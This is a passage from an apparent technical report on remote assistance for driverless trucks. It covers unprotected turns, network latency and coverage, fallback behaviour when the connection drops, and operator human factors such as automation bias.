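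Waabi also made its claim before it had run any driverless trucks in traffic. Its *From closed course to public roads* (2025) reports that its trucks first ran with nobody on board in October 2025, on a closed course. A plan Waabi filed with the Texas police covers city streets and roads with speed limits of 25 to 75 mph, but with at least two people in the truck during supervised testing.

The closest thing to an independent observation of a truck is a journalist's report in Transport Topics, *Aurora’s Autonomous Tests in Texas Keep Rolling*. It describes an Aurora truck at a busy four-way stop, where it let one vehicle go, moved forward to claim its turn and steered itself round the corner. All traffic has to stop at a four-way stop, so the truck didn't need to judge a gap in fast traffic. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Aurora's sand-hauling route in west Texas combines Interstate 20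 with local and private roads, but didn't describe the turns.

### Routing around the turn

If a truck's route avoids unprotected left turns, nobody has to confirm them. Gatik plans its routes this way where it can. It told The Next Web (2022) that its trucks would make three right turns instead of one unprotected left "because it is safer to do so". The trucks also keep to the right-hand lane as much as possible. The Robot Report compares this with the parcel company UPS, whose drivers almost never turn left, in their case to save fuel. Gatik says that because its trucks carry goods and not people, it can choose routes for safety, avoid school zones and change routes at times when many pedestrians are about.

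Replacing a left turn with three right turns suits a box truck better than a tractor-trailer, whose rear wheels may cut across the kerb at each tight corner, where pedestrians and cyclists wait. A truck that drives past its junction and turns right three times round the block also has to go straight across the main road it was on before. If there is no traffic light, TxDOT allows a tractor-trailer 10.5 seconds for that crossing, compared with 7.5 seconds for the left turn, and the traffic now comes from both sides. The detour therefore makes sense only if a signal controls the crossing. Round a block with sides of 200 metres, it adds 800 metres, or about a minute and a half at 30 km/h.

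A tractor-trailer is usually better off continuing to a junction with a green arrow. A truck leaving a side road can also turn right and then turn back further on, for example at a large roundabout. The right turn still needs a gap of 10.5 seconds, but only in the traffic from the left.

Some developers avoid local roads by using a hub-to-hub model, in which the automated truck drives only on the motorway, between depots where human drivers take over the load. Waabi began that way in Texas. Axios' *Self-driving truck company Waabi raises $1B to expand into robotaxis* (2026) reports that the company trained its trucks for local roads too because logistics companies complained that the handover added cost and friction. Urtasun and Ron say that tractor-trailers cover more than 40% of their miles on such roads. They have a commercial interest in the alternative, but the complaint is plausible,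 since each handover needs a depot, a second truck and a driver.

Routing trucks to avoid these turns works best on a fixed route, where a planner can inspect every junction in advance and the company can ask a customer to open a different gate. It fails when the only entrance to a warehouse lies across a fast road with no traffic light. The company can then pay for a light, put a driver in the cab for the last mile, or accept the turn and decide what a remote operator should confirm.

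## How much delay and lost connection can the arrangement bear?

How much delay and lost connection a truck can tolerate depends mainly on what the operator is being asked and where the truck is when the connection fails. A truck that waits behind a stop line and times its own turn can tolerate several seconds of delay, and it can lose its connection completely without becoming dangerous. It can tolerate far less if it moves as soon as an operator says "go".

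### Where the time goes

Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured the delay in a remotely driven test car in Luxembourg. They turned the steering wheel in the control room and recorded when the one in the car began to move. That movement switched on a light in front of the car's camera, and a sensor recorded when the light appeared on the operator's screen. The car stood in a car park and used a commercial 5G network.

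| Step | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Camera captures the image | about 120 ms |
| Car processes and encodes the video | 39 ms |
| Network carries the video to the operator (uplink) | 15 ms |
| Control room decodes the video | 11 ms |
| Screen displays it | 8 ms |
| Operator responds | not part of the test |
| Steering wheel in the control room registers the input | 5 ms |
| Both ends process the command | 20 ms |
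| Network carries the command to the car (downlink) | 10 ms |
| Car turns its steering | about 270 ms |

The machine part of the loop took about 500 ms, of which the mobile network accounted for only 25 ms. Provost and colleagues couldn't measure the camera and steering delays directly, so they estimated both by subtracting the other steps from the total. The median was 516 ms on 4G and 498 ms on 5G. A faster camera would shorten the delay more than a newer network would.

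Other measurements of the delay from camera to screen are similar. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports an average of 202 ms over 100 readings, also for a car. Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, measured 150 to 160 ms in a laboratory in Modena.

An operator who approves a turn doesn't steer, so the 270 ms for steering doesn't apply, though the truck still needs time to release its brakes and pull away. The operator's response is the slowest step. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that advice arrives on average "a matter of seconds" after a car requests it, including transmission time. If an operator takes 5 seconds to study a junction and answer, removing the 25 ms of network delay would shorten the exchange by about half a percent, not counting any wait for a free operator.

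These are averages on a good connection. Half of Provost and colleagues' 5G readings fell within a 56 ms range, which is very steady, but the car was parked. A truck in an area with a weak signal can wait seconds for a single packet of data.

### The delays that companies reported

Markey asked seven companies for their average and worst-case delays, both until a human begins to deal with a request and until the vehicle carries out the instruction. Most of the answers cover only transmission delay. The table combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave his staff, which appear in Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Only Aurora's vehicles are trucks.

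| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms to US centres, 250 ms to centres abroad (medians) | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Tesla | Not published | Not published |
| Aurora | Not published | Not published |

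The figures are hard to compare because the companies don't state which steps they include. The difference between Motional's figures for the two directions would make sense if the longer one covers video and the shorter one a brief command. The worst-case figures presumably apply only to a working connection, since a dropped connection has no upper limit on its delay.

Waymo and Markey's office disagree about whether it matters that some of Waymo's staff work in the Philippines. Waymo argues that distance matters much less than the route data takes through the network, and points out that its two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Markey's office replies that Waymo's own figure for the delay is two-thirds higher, or 100 ms more, for staff abroad. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so the roughly 12,000 kilometres between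 the western United States and the Philippines account for at least 60 ms of that increase. Distance does matter, then, but 100 ms is a small part of an exchange that lasts seconds.

Markey's office also warns that May Mobility's 500 ms delay may be too long for useful guidance in a dangerous situation. This would be a serious objection if the operator had to prevent a collision, but Waymo says its requests aren't meant for that, and Interiano told Markey that Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers.

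The office found no research or federal standard that sets a safe delay for remote assistance. Markey planned to introduce a bill with standards for the delay between vehicle and operator, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. A limit that covered only transmission would leave out the operator's response time, which is usually the largest part of the total delay.

### Why limits for remote driving don't fit approvals

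A remote driver steers by watching a screen and correcting the vehicle's path. If the picture is late, the driver sees the vehicle drift, turns the wheel, sees no response yet and turns it further. By the time the response appears, the driver has turned too far and has to steer back, so the vehicle can start to weave. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) tested this with lane-keeping software instead of human drivers, feeding it delayed camera images on three simulated routes. The instability appeared first on the stretches that needed the most steering.

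In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025), one paralysed participant drove using a brain-computer interface. The average lag was 0.2 seconds in a simulated town, 0.75 seconds on an obstacle course and 1.33 seconds at the Mcity test site. The participant's scores fell sharply as the lag grew, but the tasks also differed in other ways, so the lag may not be the cause.

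The remote driver's experience also matters. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) found that safety drivers intervened significantly more often when the remote driver had less than 200 km of practice. About 63% of the sharp steering manoeuvres began above 12 mph, but this doesn't prove that higher speeds cause sharp steering, because the drivers may have spent most of their time above that speed. The study also didn't vary the delay.

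Published limits on delay in remote driving vary widely. Provost and colleagues cite a 2002 study of multiplayer computer games for the claim that performance starts to degrade at 100 ms and becomes unacceptable beyond 500 ms. They also cite a 2007 review of remotely operated robots for a maximum of 170 ms. Markey's office cites a 2019 paper for the claim that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous.

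None of these numbers shows how much delay is acceptable when an operator only approves a manoeuvre. Delay can't make the operator overcorrect, because they make one decision and don't steer. It does harm only if the scene changes before the truck acts, so the limit, like the expiry time, has to depend on what the operator is asked to approve. A 300 ms limit on the network would be needlessly strict for a question about a closed lane and far too lax for one about a gap in traffic.

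### Limiting speed to suit the delay

A company that allows remote driving can reduce the harm from delay by limiting speed. Tesla told Markey that its staff can take direct control of a robotaxi only at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at no more than 10 mph. They do so only as a last resort, to move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. Tesla also checks the quality of the connection before the car accepts commands.

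The distance a vehicle needs to stop, counted from the moment a hazard appears, is

$$S = v\,(r + \tau) + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $r$ the operator's reaction time, $\tau$ the delay in both directions together and $a$ the braking rate. At 10 mph (4.5 m/s), with a reaction time of 1 second, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 3 m/s², the vehicle needs 10 metres. With a delay of 2 seconds it needs nearly 17 metres, and it would have to slow to about 6 mph to stop within 10. A fixed cap is therefore safe only if the system also refuses to work over a poor connection.

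*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* concludes that its 202 ms picture delay permits safe remote driving below 20 km/h. It bases this on how far the car travels before the operator sees what happened, which is 1.7 metres at 30 km/h. This distance leaves out the operator's reaction and the steering, each of which takes longer than the picture delay.

Waymo has a more restricted tool for moving a car that has stopped next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles until it is out of the lane. The agent doesn't steer continuously, so the delay can't make the car weave. Waymo wrote in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

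*Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the truck developer Waabi rejects real-time remote control because of latency and keeps safety-critical decisions on board. A tool like Waymo's could still help when a heavy truck needs moving out of a lane, but the operator would also have to see where the trailer was going.

### Mobile coverage away from cities

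The uplink is the most demanding part of the connection, because the truck sends video while the operator sends back only a short message. The truck's modem also transmits with much less power than a mast can. Towards the edge of the mast's range, the modem reaches its maximum power and can't compensate for further signal loss, so packets arrive late or not at all.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Multi-Connectivity Strategies for Reliable Low-Latency Uplink Communications*, Alvarez-Merino, Ramirez-Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested 5G connections in northern Denmark. They drove a car with two modems, each on a different operator's network, through Aalborg, its outskirts and a 12-kilometre rural loop. In the rural area, at 4 Mbit/s, enough for a high-definition video stream, the better network delivered 90% of packets within 309 ms but took 1.3 seconds to deliver 95%. On the other network,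 46% of packets never arrived or took more than 800 ms, which the study treats as too late to be useful for remote operation.

The downlink performed much better. Both rural networks delivered 99% of the return packets within about 140 ms. This comparison slightly overstates the downlink's advantage, because the server sent a packet back only after receiving one from the car, so the test covered the return path only when the uplink was working.

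If a truck's video freezes but the operator's answers still get through, the truck could quickly receive a "yes" based on an old picture. Making each approval expire a set time after the image was captured guards against this, and the control room should also disable the approve button when the image is too old.

A company can't rely on a map of signal strength to find these places. In central Aalborg, where the signal was strong, one network delayed nearly 4% of packets by more than 800 ms during a test at only 1 Mbit/s. A single survey of a freight route could also mislead. When Alvarez-Merino and colleagues repeated the rural drive on another date, the weaker network delivered 9% of packets late or not at all at 4 Mbit/s, instead of 46%. Results from a Danish farm road are also only a rough guide to conditions on a motorway in west Texas. The company would have to measure the uplink on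 repeated drives of its own route, using the antennas its trucks use.

A moving truck's connection also passes from one mast to the next, which engineers call a handover. *Handover Configurations in Operational 5G Networks* (2025) recorded more than 48,000 handovers on four drives across the United States between 2022 and 2024, and notes that they can cause large swings in data rate. The interruption is usually short. *Cell-Free Massive MIMO Under Mobility* (2025) gives 10 to 100 ms as the typical range specified for 5G, and the simulations in *Look Before Switch* (2025) produced an average of 43 ms. At 25 m/s, a truck travels 2.5 metres in 100 ms. A remote driver might notice an interruption of that length, but somebody approving a detour would not.

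Handovers matter even less for a truck that stops before requesting confirmation, since it normally stays connected to one mast. Weak coverage matters more, because a stopped truck remains in a dead spot that a moving one would soon leave. Engineers should therefore measure the uplink at each fixed decision point and, if it is poor, move the waiting place or install an antenna.

### Backup connections

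A truck can carry several SIM cards and connect to several networks at once. How much this helps depends on whether the truck sends all its data on one network and switches when that one deteriorates, splits the data between networks, or sends every packet on more than one. Alvarez-Merino and colleagues compared these methods using recordings from their second rural drive. The table gives some of their results at 4 Mbit/s.

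| Method | Time to deliver 99% of packets | Packets over 800 ms or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Better network alone | 2.0 s | 2.8% |
| Weaker network alone | 10 s or more | 8.8% |
| Data split between both | 10 s or more | 2.7% |
| Every packet sent on both | 0.19 s | 0.004% |

Splitting the data hardly helps because the picture still depends on packets from the weaker network. Sending everything twice works very well but doubles the data that must be paid for. The study found that duplicating packets only when the main connection is weak can be almost as reliable at lower cost. Switching is slower, because the modem reports its signal once a second and the software then takes up to another tenth of a second to react.

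Two networks protect a truck only if they fail at different times. On the second drive, delay exceeded 150 ms in 8.4% of samples on the better network and 15.3% on the weaker one. If these delays had been unrelated, both networks would have exceeded 150 ms at the same time in about 1.3% of samples. They did so in 1.6%, only slightly more often than chance would predict. Delays over 800 ms coincided far less often than chance would predict, which suggests that the two networks were worst in different places.

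That result may not hold elsewhere. Alvarez-Merino and colleagues note that rural operators often put their equipment on the same towers. A single power failure or hill can affect both networks. Two operators may also share a fibre cable from the mast, and both connections end at the same control room. Falling back from 5G to 4G also offers limited protection. Provost and colleagues explain that the common "non-standalone" form of 5G shares its core network with 4G, so a fault there can disable both.

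Satellite links don't rely on mobile masts. Alvarez-Merino and colleagues cite an earlier trial that sharply reduced delay spikes by sending packets over both 5G and satellite. *Multi-Connectivity Solutions for Rural Areas* (2024) set up a comparison of a single mobile network, two mobile networks, and a mobile network with a satellite link. The satellite antenna needs a clear view of the sky, so it won't help in a tunnel or under a bridge. Nor will it help if the control room itself is offline. In that case Waymo can transfer work between four centres, and Interiano says Aurora has plans to keep operating through network disruptions.

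The company could also install its own radio at a fixed decision point. In Modena, Cauchi and colleagues sent a car's video through roadside radio units and a 5G network at the same time. Nearly 97% of the packets they compared arrived sooner by roadside radio, but that connection dropped when the car left the units' range. Covering a whole motorway with these units would be expensive, but installing one at a depot gate or a rail crossing that the same trucks use every day would be quite practical.

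The truck can also send less video. On the second Danish drive, reducing the rate from 4 to 1 Mbit/s cut the time to deliver 99% of packets on the better network from 2.0 to 0.1 seconds. Nuro told Markey that its system adapts to network conditions in real time. But sending less video loses detail, which is serious when a distant car is already only about 10 pixels wide. A stationary truck can often lower the frame rate instead of the resolution. A sharp picture every second is enough to show that roadworks have closed a lane, though not to judge an approaching car.

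### What the truck should do when the connection fails

To detect a lost connection, the truck and the operator's station usually exchange short messages at regular intervals, and each assumes the connection has failed after several are missing. If the time allowed for missing messages is too short, ordinary delays will set off false alarms. A truck at a stop line can wait 10 seconds before treating the connection as lost, whereas a remotely driven vehicle has to start braking much sooner.

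A truck that loses contact on an open road, with no decision pending, should normally keep driving. At 25 m/s it crosses a 3-kilometre dead spot in two minutes. If it is approaching a turn that needs approval it has not yet requested, it should look for a route that needs no approval or stop at a safe place before the junction. It is better to avoid the problem by asking questions whose answers will stay valid, such as whether a site gate is open, while the truck still has good coverage.

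If the connection drops while the truck is waiting for approval, the truck stays where it is, as it does whenever an answer is missing, and tries its other networks. When the connection returns, it should send a new request with a new picture. The operator's screen should show an approval as "sent" until the truck acknowledges it, so that nobody assumes the truck is about to move.

If the connection drops after the operator approves a turn but before the truck starts it, the approval is still valid, but the operator can no longer withdraw it, for instance after noticing a motorcycle. If the operator's role is to check the truck's plan, the truck should treat the lost connection as a withdrawal and keep waiting, which only delays the turn. If the truck has stopped in a dangerous place and needs the approval to move, it may be safer to use the approval before it expires, provided the truck's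 own sensors show a clear path.

If the connection drops during the turn, the truck should finish the turn by itself and respond to the loss only once its trailer has left the junction. An automatic "stop if disconnected" rule would be most dangerous at this point, because the truck would be stranded in the junction and nobody could tell it to move.

This last rule also limits what an operator may be responsible for during a turn. If the truck needs the operator to watch for oncoming traffic until the trailer is clear, it can't finish the turn safely if the connection drops, and the company shouldn't let it start the turn.

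### Why stopping isn't always safe

The robotaxi companies describe different responses to a lost connection. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over. Zoox's can also pull over without help. Nuro says its vehicles automatically come to "a safe state", but doesn't define the term. Motional says its cars can operate safely with degraded communications but, as a precaution, they move to a safe position or stay in one and come to a controlled stop.

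Motional's rule makes sense for a car in a city, where a quiet kerb is rarely far away. A truck on a motorway may have no shoulder to stop on, particularly at roadworks or on a bridge, and a driver approaching from behind won't expect a stationary trailer. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a driver who takes 2 seconds to react and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 170 metres to stop. Beyond a crest or in fog, the driver may not see the truck from that far away.

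Stopping can also make the problem worse. If a truck stops because it has lost contact in a dead spot, it stays there, and the operator can't help it leave. Tesla's remote driving and Waymo's 2 mph tool are both meant for moving cars that have stopped somewhere they shouldn't stay, but both need a connection.

A vehicle that pulls over after losing contact may need a person to resume its trip without needing one to stay safe. Markey's office therefore goes too far in arguing that companies whose vehicles do this are conceding that the vehicles depend on remote staff. But the office is right that the fallback assumes the vehicle can get off the road without guidance. A truck that has requested help because it can't interpret a road closure may be unable to do that.

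The truck therefore needs an order of preference for where to stop. If it can still drive normally, it should continue to the next exit, rest area or depot where it can stop. If a fault prevents that, it should use the shoulder, and it should stop in a live lane only when continuing would be more dangerous. If safe stopping places are 10 kilometres apart, a truck travelling at 25 m/s must be able to drive for nearly seven minutes without human help. A developer that can't demonstrate this should keep the truck off that stretch of road, even if the truck has several mobile connections.

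If the control room fails, every truck on the route loses contact at once, but a single truck can't detect that the others have too. If they all head for the nearest lay-by, it won't have room for most of them. The company can reduce this risk by assigning each truck a different stopping place before departure, or by letting trucks with no decision pending continue to their depots.

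## How well do people judge traffic from a screen?

People with a little training can deal with a simple request from a screen in well under a minute, but researchers have rarely measured how often those people answer correctly. Most experiments record how long an answer takes, how hard the work feels and whether people like the interface. They rarely include a request that the operator ought to refuse, even though request-and-confirm exists for such cases. Nearly all the experiments also concern cars or shuttles, not trucks.

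### What the operator lacks

A driver in a cab uses sight, hearing, touch and balance, while a remote operator relies mainly on sight, as Flising and Widerstrand point out in *Visualisation and Interaction for Remote Driving* (2022). Their master's thesis on remotely operated trucks was written at Chalmers in association with Einride. They cite research suggesting that people who don't feel they are really driving behave differently from a driver in the vehicle. They also warn that an operator who misreads the screen may react too late or unpredictably.

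A flat picture lacks the depth that two eyes give. This makes little difference for oncoming traffic, because a driver's eyes are too close together to help much with a car 290 metres away. It matters more near the truck, for example when the operator has to judge whether the trailer will clear a kerb. A driver can also lean forward to see past a mirror, but an operator can't move the camera.

*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) recommends asking remote drivers about the road's slope and the car's speed, since drivers in the vehicle normally feel both. When an operator approves a turn from a standstill, the truck isn't moving, but the slope still affects how quickly it pulls away when loaded, so the screen should display the slope as a number. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) has studied whether recreating a vehicle's movements helps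 people drive it remotely. Recreating these movements would be less useful to an operator who never steers.

Touch can partly make up for the missing senses. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people watched ground and aerial vehicles for hazards. They rated their awareness higher with touch cues, alone or combined with visual cues, than with visual cues alone, and their workload didn't rise. A vibrating seat could therefore draw an operator's attention to a new request or a vehicle approaching from one side, though it couldn't show whether a gap is long enough.

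Operators also lose much of their peripheral vision, because they see the junction as several separate camera pictures. *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022) found that people responded faster and more accurately to 360-degree driving videos in a headset than on a screen. But headsets may be impractical in control rooms, where an operator might have to put one on for every request or wear it through a 12-hour shift.

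A driver's memory of the last few minutes is the hardest thing to replace. A driver who has just reached a junction may remember overtaking a cyclist 200 metres back, who could now be riding up beside the trailer. A remote operator who has just opened the request has no reason to look for a cyclist there.

### How long does it take to understand a scene?

Situation awareness means perceiving what is in the scene, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator might see a stationary queue beyond the junction, realise it is stuck behind an unloading van, and conclude that there will be no room for the trailer. In *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue that remote operators' situation awareness differs significantly from that of ordinary drivers, and that standard classifications of automated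 driving should take the remote operator into account.

Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021, *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*) studied what people notice in a scene they have only seen on video. They showed ten participants eight driving videos of motorways, other main roads, rural roads and residential streets. Whenever a video stopped, the participants described aloud what was happening and what could happen next. This is a good way to learn what people look for, but ten participants are too few to show how often operators overlook a danger.

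The closest published match to request-and-confirm is an experiment at DLR with simulated shuttle buses. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance*, analysed the results of 34 participants aged 23 to 31. All had the engineering or technical qualifications that German law requires for technical supervision. They sat at a desk with seven screens and dealt with three situations, always after the shuttle had stopped:

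- The shuttle had mistaken buildings reflected in a puddle for an obstacle, and the participant had to give it clearance to continue.
- A parked vehicle blocked the lane, and the participant had to set waypoints round it.
- The road was closed, and the participant had to choose another route.

| Task | Time to accept the request | Time from acceptance to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Give clearance | 7.1 s | 33.4 s |
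| Set waypoints | 7.6 s | 50.8 s |
| Choose a route | 6.4 s | 46.3 s |

Giving clearance took about 40 seconds in all, although it was the simplest of the three tasks. On a road with 600 vehicles an hour, six or seven would pass a waiting truck in that time. "Go now" therefore probably works only if the operator has already been watching the junction for a while.

The 33 seconds is not a measure of how long people need to understand an unfamiliar scene, because the experimenter had taken the participants through all three situations beforehand and they knew the puddle was harmless. Much of the time may have gone on finding the right information on seven screens and operating the controls. Waymo's figure of "a matter of seconds" for an average answer suggests that experienced staff with a simpler tool can be much faster. A new and confusing scene could take longer than 33 seconds.

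Schrank and colleagues also had the participants do a memory task while they worked, to imitate the distractions of a control room. A voice read out a digit every five seconds, and they said whether it matched the digit one or two places earlier. In the puddle situation, the harder version lowered their self-rated situation awareness from 7.8 to 5.9, on a scale from −5 to 13. It hardly changed the time they took to give clearance. But they always worked without the memory task first, so practice may have hidden some of the slowdown.

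The experiment can't show whether the participants' answers were safe. Schrank and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and the screen suggested "Give Clearance", which was the correct answer every time. A participant could have clicked on the suggestion without looking at the road and still been right.

Other work at DLR suggests that more time and sensor data help people understand a scene. For *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop*, Reisinger (2025) ran a simulator experiment with 47 participants, varying the lead time they had before taking over an automated vehicle in city traffic. More lead time was especially helpful in complex situations, and adding sensor data to the video also improved performance. These participants had to drive the vehicle, so the benefit may be smaller for someone who only approves a turn.

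Researchers at DLR also asked 37 people to decide when an automated vehicle, though not a truck, could turn left at a busy urban junction. The camera perspective affected how long people took, and the best perspective depended on the scene. Schrank (2026) reports in *User-Centered Development and Evaluation of an Adaptive and Modular Human-Machine Interface* that replacing the usual driver's view brought no major benefit across a wider set of measures. Highlighting other road users on the video was more useful. In poor visibility, it significantly reduced collisions and mental workload and improved situation awareness. When a truck is in fog, its operator would probably gain more from boxes round the approaching cars than from a higher camera, as long as the truck has detected the cars.

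### Choosing a path through road works

Operators find it easier to choose a path suggested by the vehicle than to make one themselves. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Introducing ROADS*, using a simulation of automated vehicles approaching road works on a three-lane road at about 120 km/h. The 23 participants had an average age of 24 and no experience of remote control. They guided the vehicles in three ways: picking one of up to three suggested paths, clicking a series of waypoints, or drawing a path with the mouse.

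Each participant tried every method with one, two, three and four vehicles requesting help at once, which made 30 requests per person. Participants had 120 seconds to get all the vehicles through. Each vehicle had to travel 600 metres and already had a path for the first 200. The simulation had no latency, and the vehicles controlled their own speed and avoided collisions.

| Measure | Choosing a path | Waypoints | Drawing a path |
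|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 82 | 65 | 58 |
| Deviation from the middle of the lane (lower is better) | 96 | 132 | 130 |
| Fewest inputs needed per request | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The lane deviation is summed along the route, so it is only meaningful for comparing the methods. Participants clearly preferred choosing a path, and they left vehicles waiting for less time with that method. Drawing became much worse as requests accumulated, and participants missed far more requests when four vehicles needed help at once. With several requests open, they spent about 30% of their viewing time on a second vehicle's picture and only a few percent on the list of waiting requests. A control room therefore can't rely on operators to notice an urgent request in a list.

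Choosing a path had an advantage partly because of the experiment's design, which required fewer inputs for it than for the other methods. The comparison is still fair for a company deciding which method to buy, because needing fewer inputs is the main attraction of letting the vehicle plan.

The paper's statements about satisfaction contradict its results. Lower scores are better on its scale, and choosing a path had the best score, but the abstract says this method led to lower satisfaction. The paper also concludes that participants were happiest with two requests at once, but the score for two was worse than for one. These contradictions don't affect the results for workload or missed requests.

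The main limitation of the evidence for request-and-confirm is that the vehicle always suggested at least one path that worked. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that a real system might recommend a poor one. Their results show that people like working from a vehicle's suggestions and can do so quickly, but they don't show whether people would notice a suggested path that led into an excavated lane. An interface that makes approval easy could make operators more likely to miss such an error.

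### What operators need to see

Asking experts is a common way to decide what belongs on the screen. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) asked nine people with at least a year's experience of remote operation to rate 57 items of information as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2). Five rated the items for remote driving and four for remote assistance. Wolf and Diermeyer then built a display from the items useful for remote assistance and had 36 people try it online and rate the items too.

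| Item, during remote assistance | Experts | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Camera video | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Vehicle speed | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Who is in control | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| The vehicle's predicted path | 1.75 | 1.56 |
| Map | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| Latency | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Sound from outside | 1.50 | 0.64 |

The online participants probably undervalued latency because their test didn't include any. They clicked through a series of photographs to move a car about 50 metres along a residential street, with no moving traffic and no connection that could drop. The experts' rating is the better guide for a truck operator, who may be looking at an out-of-date picture.

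Experts' opinions can also be misleading, especially when only four experts are asked. They rated highlighting other road users at 0.75 for remote assistance, below "nice to have", although in Schrank's experiments it reduced collisions in poor visibility. They rated an explanation of the vehicle's reasoning at 0.50. An engineer should therefore test a low-rated feature on the actual task before leaving it out.

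Wolf and Diermeyer also compared a display that always showed everything with one that hid some items while the vehicle was driving itself. Participants took 76.7 seconds on average with the full display and 64.8 with the changing one, which they rated as easier to use. But everyone used the full display first and then repeated the same drive with the changing one, so they may have improved with practice. A third of them saw no difference between the two, and four complained that both displays contained too much information for the task.

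The Chalmers thesis is closer to freight. Flising and Widerstrand were concerned that large, overlapping screens would tire truck operators and slow their reactions. They tested two rounds of prototypes on volunteers, including Einride employees. The first round compared written instructions with icons, and the second used icons to prompt the operator's next steps. The work led to six design guidelines. Flising and Widerstrand left out sound and touch because their equipment couldn't provide them, and they designed for an operator who may have to drive the truck. The guidelines therefore need testing before anyone applies them to an approve button.

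Another Swedish project, HAVOC, did use trucks. According to Colley and colleagues, 15 participants monitored 10 automated trucks at once and had to help with five events, two of them by driving with a steering wheel and pedals. Participants complained that they lacked an all-round view and didn't know when the automation could take over again. In a request-and-confirm system, the screen should likewise show how the truck is acting on the operator's answer, for example "approved, waiting for a gap". Otherwise the operator may think the truck hasn't received the answer.

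### What happens when almost every answer is yes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough. The road-works and shuttle experiments couldn't detect it because the machine was never wrong in them. The best-known evidence comes from aviation.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. Some had an automated aid that was usually right and told them when something needed attention. These students responded correctly to only 59% of the events that the aid failed to mention, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it and the students knew that the instruments were reliable.

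The experiment tested students in a simple simulator rather than professional operators, though airline pilots have made the same kinds of mistake in simulators. A truck operator's task is probably harder than the students', because the students had dials with a definite reading, while the operator has to find evidence against the truck's request in a video picture, where a distant car may be only 10 pixels wide.

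People also miss things because they are rare. For their paper *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in a laboratory task modelled on baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Unsafe turns may be far rarer than that. In the earlier example, an operator who checks turns would see an unsafe plan once in 10,000 requests.

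Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues indicate that people who rarely find a target don't see any worse. Instead, they demand stronger evidence before they report one. Psychologists express the ability to tell two cases apart as

$$d' = z(c) - z(f),$$

where $c$ and $f$ are, as before, the shares of unsafe plans caught and of sound plans wrongly rejected, and $z$ turns each share into a distance on the normal curve. An operator who catches 60% and wrongly rejects 1% has a $d'$ of about 2.58. Suppose that months of sound requests make this operator more reluctant to refuse, so that they wrongly reject only 0.1%. With the same $d'$, they would catch only about 30% of the unsafe plans. A manager who looked only at needless refusals would think the operator had improved.

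Experience on the job can make this worse. Most unsafe turns don't end in a crash, because an oncoming driver brakes or the truck's own software stops it in time. The operator sees the truck get across and concludes that approving the turn was fine. But refusing a safe turn causes a visible delay and perhaps a call from the dispatcher.

People also miss more when they watch for long periods, an effect called the vigilance decrement. In a wartime study for the British air force, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. After about half an hour, they began to miss more of the double steps. This effect applies mainly to operators who watch trucks continuously, as Einride's do. Operators who respond to individual requests have a reason to look at the screen each time, but they can still start approving requests without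 looking properly.

Both problems are worse when an operator checks a planned manoeuvre than when they release a stopped truck. If a truck requests confirmation before every turn, the operator sees a long series of sound plans and can easily learn to stop checking. When a truck stops because it can't interpret something, the operator has a reason for doubt, and a larger share of these requests may deserve a refusal.

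### Which interface choices have evidence behind them

Engineers can try to counteract these habits through the design of the request, but little of the evidence for this approach comes from remote vehicle operation.

The screen can offer "approve" and "refuse" as equal choices, or it can preselect "approve". None of the remote-operation experiments described here compared the two. The aviation results suggest that a wrong recommendation would mislead many operators, but they concern an instruction from an aid, not button layout. Offering equal choices is still sensible because it is easy to do, although the case for it rests on reasoning rather than a direct test. The buttons should be the same size, and pressing the Enter key shouldn't approve anything by default. The question should also name the manoeuvre, as the Austin case shows.

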